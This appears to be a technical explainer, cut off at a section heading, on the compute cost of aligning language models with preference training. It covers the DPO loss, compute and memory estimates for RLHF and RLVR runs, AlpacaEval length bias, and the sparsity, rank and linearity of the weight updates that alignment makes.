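# Reducing the compute cost of preference alignment of large language models

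## What preference alignment is and where its compute goes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that takes most of the training compute, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not dependably answer questions. Developers then train it on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and the one saved at the end of SFT is called the SFT checkpoint.

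Preference alignment usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It adjusts the model's weights to make better answers more likely, using judgements by people or another model about which answers are better. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) describe pretraining followed by fine-tuning and preference alignment as the standard way to adapt a model. Some projects then add reinforcement learning, as the Allen Institute for AI did for the reasoning version of its open model Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report gains at each of the three steps after pretraining: SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

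### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser). Much of the research on cheaper alignment uses pairs from one public dataset, *UltraFeedback* (2023), in which GPT-4 scored answers that various models had written to the same prompts. According to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the two-answer version of the dataset takes the highest-scoring of four answers as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. The gap in quality therefore varies widely between pairs, and the labels reflect biases in GPT-4's scoring, including a bias toward longer answers.

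The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model first. This is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r(x, y). Its training loss on one pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that one answer beats another to be σ of the difference between their scores. Developers then train the language model to maximise the average, over prompts and over its own answers, of

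r(x, y) − β · log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT checkpoint. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like. Too much training against it causes over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while answer quality falls.

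Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, and it is short. The penalised objective has a known best solution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the reward can be read off from the solution:

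r(x, y) = β · log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of the optimal one, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

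The quantity inside σ is the margin. At the first step the trained model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer e^10 times as likely as under the reference and the rejected answer e^10 times less likely, the margin is 2 and the loss is about 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

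### Training on the model's own answers

DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keeps generating new data as the model trains. The model answers a batch of prompts, and a reward model scores the answers. An update then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, and the updated model answers the next batch of prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute the heavy compute use of these methods to the repeated sampling, and note that the updates can also be unstable.

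Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop and replaces the reward model with a program: one that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, say, or runs code against tests. Strictly it is not preference alignment, since nobody's preference enters. It belongs here because researchers have tested the idea of extrapolating from early checkpoints most thoroughly on RLVR runs. A common algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

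A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G),

its reward minus the average of the group of G answers. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing, although the compute to generate the answers is already gone.

### Counting operations and memory

For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss changes with each activation and each weight. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N operations per token in total. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses this figure to estimate pretraining compute. The figure leaves out the part of attention that grows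 with the length of the text, which is small for answers of a few hundred tokens but not for reasoning traces of 30,000.

DPO trains one model on both answers, at 6N per token, and runs the frozen reference model over them, at 2N. That makes 8N.

Classical RLHF can need four models in memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. If all four are the same size, each token takes 2N FLOPs to generate, 2N each for the reference and reward models to process, and 6N each to train the language model and the value model, or about 18N in total. RLVR with GRPO needs less because it has no value model and replaces the reward model with a checking program that uses almost no compute. Many recent recipes, including Olmo 3's, also drop the KL penalty and with it the reference model. That leaves 2N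 for generation and 6N for training, or 8N in total, the same as DPO.

By this count, RLVR takes no more compute per token than DPO, but generation uses the hardware less efficiently. A GPU processes all the tokens of an answer at once in training, whereas in generation it produces them one at a time and has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each one. Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training for their 32-billion-parameter model, and the training machines still spent three quarters of their time waiting. They estimate that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training for that model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. Other reports from 2026 also describe more hardware for generation than for training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 16 GPUs for generation and 8 for training, the *Mellum2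 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training machines and a larger group for generation, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training in a much bigger run.

Memory is a separate constraint, and it often determines what hardware a method needs. Running a model at the usual 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. Training with AdamW, the standard optimizer, typically takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 8 for running averages of the gradient and its square. Training the same model therefore takes 112 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte A100 can hold, even before counting the activations that the backward pass needs. By the same calculation, RLHF with four 7-billion-parameter models, two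 of them in training, takes about 250 gigabytes.

This is why methods that run models without training them can save more than you would expect from their operation counts. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on eight A100s, but needed just one 24-gigabyte A10 for the part of their method that only generates and scores answers.

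### One DPO run, worked through

Their baseline makes a good test of the arithmetic. It is zephyr-7b-dpo, an open chat model that the company Hugging Face trained with DPO for one pass over about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 128 pairs to a step, 478 steps in all. In the training set the chosen answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Assume that the prompt takes 150 tokens and that the model reads it once with each answer. Then:

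- tokens per pair: 319 + 277 + 2 × 150 = 896
- tokens in the run: 61,000 × 896 ≈ 55 million
- operations: 55 million × 8 × 7 billion ≈ 3×10^18

An A100 can do about 3.1×10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but no real run reaches that peak. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* assumes 40% of it, and Ettinger and colleagues measured 41 to 43% in their own pretraining on newer GPUs. At 40%, the DPO run should take a little under 7 A100-hours.

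Zheng and colleagues report about 12 hours, which would put the utilisation near 23%. The gap is reasonable for a rule of thumb. Padding may account for some of it, since software often fills short answers with blank tokens to match the longest in the batch. Recomputation may also contribute, because many training set-ups save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward one, which raises 8N to 10N and the estimate to 8.5 hours. The prompt length is also a guess, and at 300 tokens instead of 150 the estimate is about 9 hours.

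At the cloud price used in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, 1.50 dollars per GPU-hour, the run costs about 10 dollars by the estimate and 18 dollars by the reported figure. By comparison, pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about 26,000 dollars, according to the same source.

### What published runs have cost

Post-training Olmo 3 took far more compute than aligning Zephyr. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost 2.75 million dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. Post-training took about 9 of those days. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times because they had no theory for predicting the right settings. A sweep over learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, or up to 1,150 H100-hours for each candidate. The model is more than four times Zephyr's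 size, and the dataset holds up to 200,000 pairs of answers with long reasoning traces. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using about 113,000 H100-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1.

Long reinforcement learning runs are at the high end of compute use. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, cites a figure from DeepScaleR's developers that replicating a run in the style of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes at least 70,000 A100-hours with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That is nearly 6,000 times the compute of the Zephyr run, for a model about a fifth of the size. DeepScaleR's own run on a model of that size took 3,800 A100-hours, so the 70,000 figure is better read as the compute needed for a direct copy than as the minimum possible.

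*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest systematic study. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 on a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model. Many of these hours go to generating answers. In a default step, the model writes 16 answers of up to about 14,000 tokens to each of 48 prompts, so one step can generate about 11 million tokens, whereas a step of the Zephyr run processes about 115,000. The 100,000-GPU-hour run also lasted about 7,400 steps, compared with 478 for Zephyr.

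| Run | Model size | Reported or implied cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DPO | 7 billion | about 12 A100-hours | Zheng and colleagues |
| DeepScaleR, RLVR | 1.5 billion | 3,800 A100-hours | Zhu and colleagues |
| Copy of an R1-style run, estimate | 1.5 billion | at least 70,000 A100-hours | Zhu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RLVR | not given | 100,000 H800-hours | Khatri and colleagues |
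| ScaleRL, longest run | 8 billion | 100,000 GB200-hours | Khatri and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, extra reinforcement learning | 32 billion | about 113,000 H100-hours | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | 501 billion, 23 billion active per token | up to 7 million GB300-hours | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The GPU hours in the table can't be compared directly, because an H100 does roughly three times the arithmetic of an A100 per hour, and the GB200 and GB300 do even more. The Beam figure also assumes that all 10,500 GPUs ran for the whole four-week campaign. Even so, reinforcement learning compute is clearly rising. Khatri and colleagues note that the R1-Zero run used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and that some leading developers have increased their reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between model generations.

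Later hours also buy less than early ones. Khatri and colleagues fit the reward R after compute C with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R_0 is the starting reward, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its gain, and B the steepness. With B equal to 1, three quarters of the gain arrives by 3 times C_mid, and reaching nine tenths takes 9 times C_mid. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that most runs end long before any ceiling shows, and also fits a straight line in the logarithm of compute. On that law every doubling buys the same increment, so the second half of a run adds only as much as the last doubling before it did. Both laws describe rewards that a program can check. Neither one shows that preference training behaves alike, but they explain the attraction of getting the late gains some cheaper way.

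### The cost identity

All of this fits into one line of bookkeeping:

total cost = (number of runs × steps per run × cost per step) + cost of choosing a model + added cost of serving it.

For the Zephyr run as reported, the first bracket is 1 × 478 × about 90 GPU-seconds, or about 12 GPU-hours. Few projects stop at one run. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tried five learning rates for each model in their main DPO comparisons, which would raise Zephyr's total to about 60 GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs.

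Choosing a model requires generating and scoring answers from each candidate, which can take a substantial share of compute. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used about 11,850 H100-hours on DPO sweeps over eight models, roughly 29% of it for evaluation. A project with the same split could save at most about 71% of its compute by reducing training alone.

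The serving term is zero for most methods because they produce a single model of the usual size. It matters for methods that combine two models while generating answers. Zhu and colleagues describe one such method, DeRa, which mixes the outputs of the reference and aligned models at every token, roughly doubling decoding time and memory. An extra forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4×10^10 operations per token, so after about 220 million served tokens, the extra passes have used as many operations as the entire Zephyr training run. A busy service reaches that total quickly, but a researcher comparing alignment strengths on a few thousand prompts stays below it.

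| Family of methods | Term it cuts | Term it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run early | steps per run | choosing a model |
| Picking the starting checkpoint and settings from short trials | number of full runs | choosing a model |
| Extrapolating from a partly trained model | steps per run | choosing a model |
| Extrapolating reinforcement learning runs from their first steps | steps per run | choosing a model |
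| Averaging, rescaling or transferring finished runs | number of runs | choosing a model; serving, if two models answer together |
| Low-rank adapters, losses without a reference model | cost per step | number of runs, if they need fresh tuning |
| Smaller preference datasets | steps per run | choosing the data, which can itself require training |

Because the first three terms multiply, savings on different terms compound. For example, halving both the number of steps and the compute per step cuts their product to a quarter. Savings on the same term may not compound, since a run already stopped at a fifth of its length leaves few steps for a second method to remove. Published savings also tend to cover only part of the identity. The 75% saving that Zheng and colleagues report for extrapolation includes the search for the extrapolation length, but it compares one run with another, with the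 training settings already known.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its two win rates

Saving compute counts only if the resulting model is as good, and most of the work on reducing the compute used in preference alignment measures quality with AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark has 805 instructions chosen to resemble what users ask. The model under test answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, compares the answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 baseline. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer.

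GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its raw win rate by writing more. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a length-controlled win rate in 2024. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length between the two answers. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

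Length control raises the scores of models that write short answers and lowers the scores of those that write long ones. Sun and colleagues tested the SFT checkpoint behind Zephyr, whose answers averaged 824 characters, and it scored 4.3% raw and 8.1% length-controlled. After two rounds of DPO, the second on pairs the model had generated itself, answers averaged 2,575 characters and the scores were 36.9% raw and 33.3% length-controlled. Most of the improvement remains after length control, which reduces it from 32.6 to 25.2 percentage points. The choice of metric can also change which of two methods scores higher. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B, the alignment loss SLiC-HF scores higher than KTO, another alignment loss, on the raw rate (13.7% against 12.4%) but lower on the length-controlled rate (12.3% against 14.2%).

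Length deserves suspicion because the chosen answers in UltraFeedback are on average 42 tokens longer than the rejected ones, so a model can lower its DPO loss partly by learning to write longer answers. A method that amplifies the effects of training will also amplify this tendency.

Small differences on AlpacaEval mean little. With 805 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 15% a standard error of up to about 1.3 percentage points, and variation between training runs adds to this. The benchmark also does not measure the alignment tax, the loss of ability on other tasks that preference training can cause. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.4% to 15.1% but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.7% to 30.4%.

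## How alignment training changes a model's weights

Any method that skips part of a training run relies on an assumption about what the skipped part would have done to the weights. The quantity in question is the weight update,

Δθ = θ_1 − θ_0,

where θ_0 holds the weights before a training stage and θ_1 the weights after it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Δθ is a list of 7 billion differences. Most weights sit in matrices, and ΔW denotes the part of Δθ that belongs to one matrix.

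Papers describe Δθ as small, sparse, low-rank or linear, and often conflate these properties. They are distinct, and each would allow a different way of saving compute.

| Property | Meaning | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Δθ is short enough that quality changes almost in a straight line along it | Moving further along Δθ with a predictable effect |
| Sparse | Most entries of Δθ are zero | Sending, storing or training only the weights that change |
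| Low-rank | Each ΔW is a sum of a few very simple matrices | Training or storing a few vectors in place of each matrix |
| Linear in time | After t steps the weights are close to θ_0 + t·v, with v fixed | Predicting a late checkpoint from early ones |

A weight update ΔW can be small, sparse, low-rank or linear in time, and a 4-by-4 matrix is enough to show that these properties are distinct. If ΔW after t steps has 0.001t on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it is sparse, because three quarters of its entries are zero, but it has the maximum rank of 4. If all 16 entries equal 0.001t instead, ΔW has rank 1 but no zeros. Both updates grow linearly with t. Replacing t with t² makes their growth nonlinear without changing the zeros or the rank. Multiplying either original update by 1,000 makes it no longer small, but does not change its sparsity, rank or linearity.

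### Size

The usual measure of the size of a weight change is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Zheng and colleagues computed it for zephyr-7b-dpo, the model discussed in the previous section. The distance was 0.9882 from the pretrained model to the SFT checkpoint and 0.0357 from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, so SFT moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO. These figures appear to be averages over blocks of weights, not distances for the whole model, so their ratio is more informative than their absolute values. The root-mean-square change per weight during DPO was 6.3×10⁻⁶.

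The distance from the pretrained model to the DPO checkpoint is 0.9889. It would be 0.9882 + 0.0357 = 1.0239 if DPO had continued in the direction of the SFT update, and √(0.9882² + 0.0357²) = 0.9888 if DPO had moved at a right angle to it. DPO therefore moved the weights almost perpendicular to the SFT update, so extending that update would not have predicted DPO's direction.

According to Zheng and colleagues, preference training should generally produce small weight updates because of the KL penalty and because recipes typically use learning rates around 5×10⁻⁷ for only 400 to 500 steps. The size of the update also depends on the method. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports average update norms of 10.75 for SFT, 0.79 for DPO and 0.01 for DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that is a variant of GRPO.

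### Sparsity, and how much of it is rounding

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. Reinforcement learning, which they define to include DPO and similar losses, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices.

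They also retrained a DPO model from the start, updating only the subnetwork of weights that had changed the first time. It averaged 41.9 on their test tasks, compared with 40.3 for the original. This doesn't save compute by itself, because finding the subnetwork took a full training run. Reusing one run's subnetwork in another would save some compute, but two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

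The percentage of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues ignore differences up to 10⁻⁵. The highest percentage they list, 96.0% for a model trained with KTO, falls to 71.8% with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is large for preference training, given that the typical change in zephyr-7b-dpo was 6.3×10⁻⁶.

Most of the remaining sparsity comes from rounding. The master copy of each weight has 32 bits, but the model usually runs on a copy in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO, but about 99% of the BF16 values stay the same. Rounding to BF16 removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256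 of the weight, which is 7.8×10⁻⁵ for a weight of 0.02. The master copy accumulates these small changes until they are large enough to alter the BF16 value. For a weight of 0.02, this takes AdamW about 26 steps in the same direction at the paper's learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, and would take about 156 at Zephyr's 5×10⁻⁷.

In tests at other precisions, too, fewer weights changed when they were stored less precisely. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that 97.6% of the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model stayed the same across an update when stored in FP16, a finer 16-bit format, and 99.9% in an 8-bit one. The effect was weak at 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a result by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in 32 bits removes the sparsity.

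Rounding doesn't explain which weights visibly change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a test suited to BF16 and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear, as expected if rounding caused it. But five RLVR runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, the overlap between two runs (weights changed in both, divided by weights changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the starting model steers updates toward certain regions, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

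Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to training on text that already has high probability under the model. They found 91.2% of weights unchanged after SFT on answers the model had sampled itself, while switching off the KL penalty in a GRPO run barely changed the figure (69.8% with it, 68.8% without). Their counterexample is zephyr-7b-beta, another DPO model in the Zephyr family, where under 8% of the weights were unchanged, so a preference update can be dense. That figure should not be applied to zephyr-7b-dpo, however. If zephyr-7b-dpo's root-mean-square change of 6.3×10⁻⁶ is typical of all its matrices, at most 40% of its weights can have moved by more than 10⁻⁵, and at least 60% would count as unchanged under the same test.

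So the sparsity comes largely from how software stores the weights, and it does not mean that 99% of the arithmetic in training was wasted. It still helps when moving weights between machines. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky cut the data sent to each generating machine from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes per update.

### Rank and singular values

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple ones:

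ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ.

Each term detects one pattern in the layer's input (v_i) and adds one pattern to its output (u_i), with strength σ_i, the singular value. The u's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the rank is the number of terms with non-zero strength. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its singular values are 4 and 2. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, here 16 + 4 = 20, so the first term's norm is 4/√20, or 89%, of the matrix's norm.

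If one term were enough, a 4,096-by-4,096 update with 16.8 million entries would shrink to two vectors with 8,192 numbers between them.

Mukherjee and colleagues found instead that updates from DPO, KTO, GRPO and another reinforcement learning method had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. But rank counts every non-zero term equally, however small, so a little noise is enough to make any matrix full-rank. Cai and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the strongest term. They took the SVD of every ΔW, kept only the first term, scaled it up to match the full update's norm, and added it to the base model. Across their reinforcement learning runs, the rebuilt models kept on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy.

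In the DAPO run, the first term had only 19.3% of the update's norm, so it had to be multiplied by about five to match the full norm. The experiment therefore shows that one strongly amplified direction per matrix can replace the whole update, but not that the rest of the update is close to zero. When Cai and colleagues varied the multiplier, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full-norm setting, which is still well above the first term's original size.

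The result is much weaker for DPO. In a model trained with DPO on mathematical solution steps, keeping only the first term gave 62% of the full model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and keeping half of all the terms gave 88%. Since the base model could already solve some of the problems, the first term may account for much less than 62% of the gain from training. I'd treat the one-direction finding as applying only to reinforcement learning until someone repeats it on ordinary preference data.

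### Straight paths through training

Linearity describes how closely the weights follow a straight line during training, so measuring it requires a series of checkpoints rather than just the two endpoints compared for the earlier properties. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. They then computed R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 when the fit is perfect.

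They report twelve RLVR runs and, for comparison, one SFT run. The RLVR runs cover three algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each RLVR run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. In the SFT run, 26% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, and the median was 0.43.

A straight-line fit to a random walk with no drift gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, however long the walk, because such a walk tends to end some distance from where it began. With an R² of 0.43, the SFT weights therefore seem to have moved much like a random walk, while the RLVR medians are well above that level. This comparison is rough because the SFT run used a different model and dataset from the main RLVR run, and a learning rate of 10⁻³, whereas most of the RLVR runs used 10⁻⁶.

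The fits also leave out weights that never changed. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues counted 53.8% of weights as unchanged in the finished DeepScaleR model. Wang and colleagues' main example uses checkpoints from that model, so the linear trend there may describe only about half of its weights.

Outputs turned out to be linear too. Wang and colleagues had the base model write solutions to competition problems, then measured how likely each later checkpoint found every token of that fixed text. The median R² for the log-probabilities was between 0.73 and 0.84. This is surprising, because a layer multiplies its weights by its input, and both drift during training. With W_t = W_0 + t·ΔW and x_t = x_0 + t·Δx, where ΔW and Δx are now the changes per step, the layer's output is

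W_t x_t = W_0 x_0 + t·(ΔW x_0 + W_0 Δx) + t²·ΔW Δx.

The last term would make the path curve, but it is the product of two small changes and was negligible in the layer examined.

Cai and colleagues fitted the strongest output direction, u_1, linearly to the model's accuracy rather than to time, with an average R² of 0.914. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply SVD to a weight matrix's whole series of checkpoints and find that movement along its main direction is nearly linear in time, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

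### Why the path might be straight

The simplest explanation for why successive training steps point in nearly the same direction is that the weights don't move far. Over a short enough distance, the gradient hardly changes. A low learning rate and a KL penalty both help keep the distance short. Zhu and colleagues argue in *The Path Not Taken* that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers limits the KL divergence of each step even when the loss has no KL penalty.

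Wang and colleagues reject this explanation, along with two others:

- **Small updates.** Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁵, damaged accuracy but left the median R² at 0.84.
- **AdamW.** Its running averages might smooth a jagged path. Plain gradient descent without momentum gave a median of 0.81.
- **SFT before reinforcement learning.** A run straight from a pretrained model gave 0.87, the highest of all.

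Their runs also had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty can't be a necessary cause. The argument that small updates aren't the cause is less convincing, because a 5% change in a weight close to zero is tiny in absolute terms, and a tenfold higher learning rate may still be low enough to keep updates small.

One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps pushing the weights in the same direction is that noise in its training signal averages out. RLVR gives every token of an answer the same credit or blame, depending on whether the final answer was right, so good steps in failed answers lose probability and bad steps in lucky ones gain it. Over many answers these errors mostly cancel, leaving a push toward patterns that are common in successful answers.

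According to a supporting theorem, the average GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction. That direction is the average, over the starting model's successful answers, of the gradient that would make each answer more likely. The possible deviation grows with how far the weights have moved and how much those gradients differ between answers. The proof assumes "lazy training", meaning that the weights move so little that the gradient of each answer's log-probability barely changes. It also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and assumes rewards are 0 or 1.

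I think the theorem supports the explanation it was meant to replace. It concerns the average gradient, in which the noise has already cancelled out, and its bound is tight only while the weights have moved only a little. It also fixes the direction but not the speed, because the direction is multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. This factor rises from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

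The direct evidence for noise comes from an SFT experiment in which Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, so that the model sometimes learned to avoid the right token. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell again as they added more noise. Noise does seem to straighten the path, but 0.58 is still lower than the R² of every RLVR run. Flipping a share q of the signs also multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2q, so the weights may have moved less far in the noisy runs, which could also explain the straighter path. An SFT run with RLVR's model and learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

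### What remains unshown for DPO

Wang and colleagues say that their results may not extend to RLHF with a learned reward model. DPO is further away still, since it uses a fixed set of pairs and no sampled rewards. Its gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

where m is the margin. Under the lazy-training assumption the bracket stays roughly constant, so the average gradient does start out in a fixed direction. But the factor σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair at the first step and only 0.12 once the margin reaches 2. As the model learns the easy pairs they lose most of their pull, and the average turns toward the hard ones. I would expect a DPO path to be fairly straight early on and to bend later, though this is a deduction and not a measurement.

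Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, but DPO recipes often raise it and then lower it, as Mukherjee and colleagues did in their DPO run. Under that schedule, the weights would move more slowly toward the end of training even if they followed a perfectly straight path.

Much of the change in Zephyr's weights may be random. AdamW moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so 478 steps of 5×10⁻⁷ would add up to 2.4×10⁻⁴ if they all went in the same direction, and to about √478 × 5×10⁻⁷, or 1.1×10⁻⁵, if their directions were random. The measured change, 6.3×10⁻⁶, is much closer to the random figure. A steady drift could still be responsible for most of the improvement, but it would make up only a small part of how far a typical weight moved.

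### Straight lines between checkpoints

A curved training path does not rule out a useful straight line between its ends. Consider the models

θ(γ) = (1 − γ)·θ_0 + γ·θ_1, with γ between 0 and 1.

Blending the weights of two working models often gives another working model, although there is no general reason to expect this in a network with billions of weights, and training never produced most of these blends. Two well-trained networks are usually joined by some path along which the loss stays low, a finding called mode connectivity. Zheng and colleagues note that a straight line is often enough. They tested this by blending several open DPO and RLHF models with their SFT checkpoints. The blends wrote fluent answers, and their scores from two reward models fell between those of the SFT and aligned models and rose with γ.

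Short distances help to explain this. At the midpoint, the loss can exceed the average of the losses at the two ends by at most M·‖Δθ‖²/8, where ‖Δθ‖ is the distance between the ends and M is the strongest curvature along the line. Because this bound grows with the square of the distance, it is nearly 800 times lower for a line 28 times shorter if the curvature is the same. Interpolating between an SFT checkpoint and its DPO model is therefore much safer than interpolating between the pretrained model and the SFT checkpoint.

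Models from different bases lack this protection, and they have another problem: their neurons don't correspond. Take a tiny network with two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = a_1·max(0, w_1 x) + a_2·max(0, w_2 x).

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when the networks behave identically, because their neurons may be in a different order. For example, a two-neuron network that computes a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x) returns x for every input when w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and the network still returns x. But averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always returns 0. Nothing makes models pretrained from different random starting points order their neurons the same way. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint start with the same order, and a short training stage is unlikely to change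 it much.

None of this guarantees anything for γ above 1, where ExPO, Zheng and colleagues' extrapolation method, is used to search for better models. Extrapolation beyond θ_1 relies only on the assumption that the curvature stays low, since it lacks the working model at each end of the line that interpolation between two checkpoints has.

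## Stopping a preference training run early

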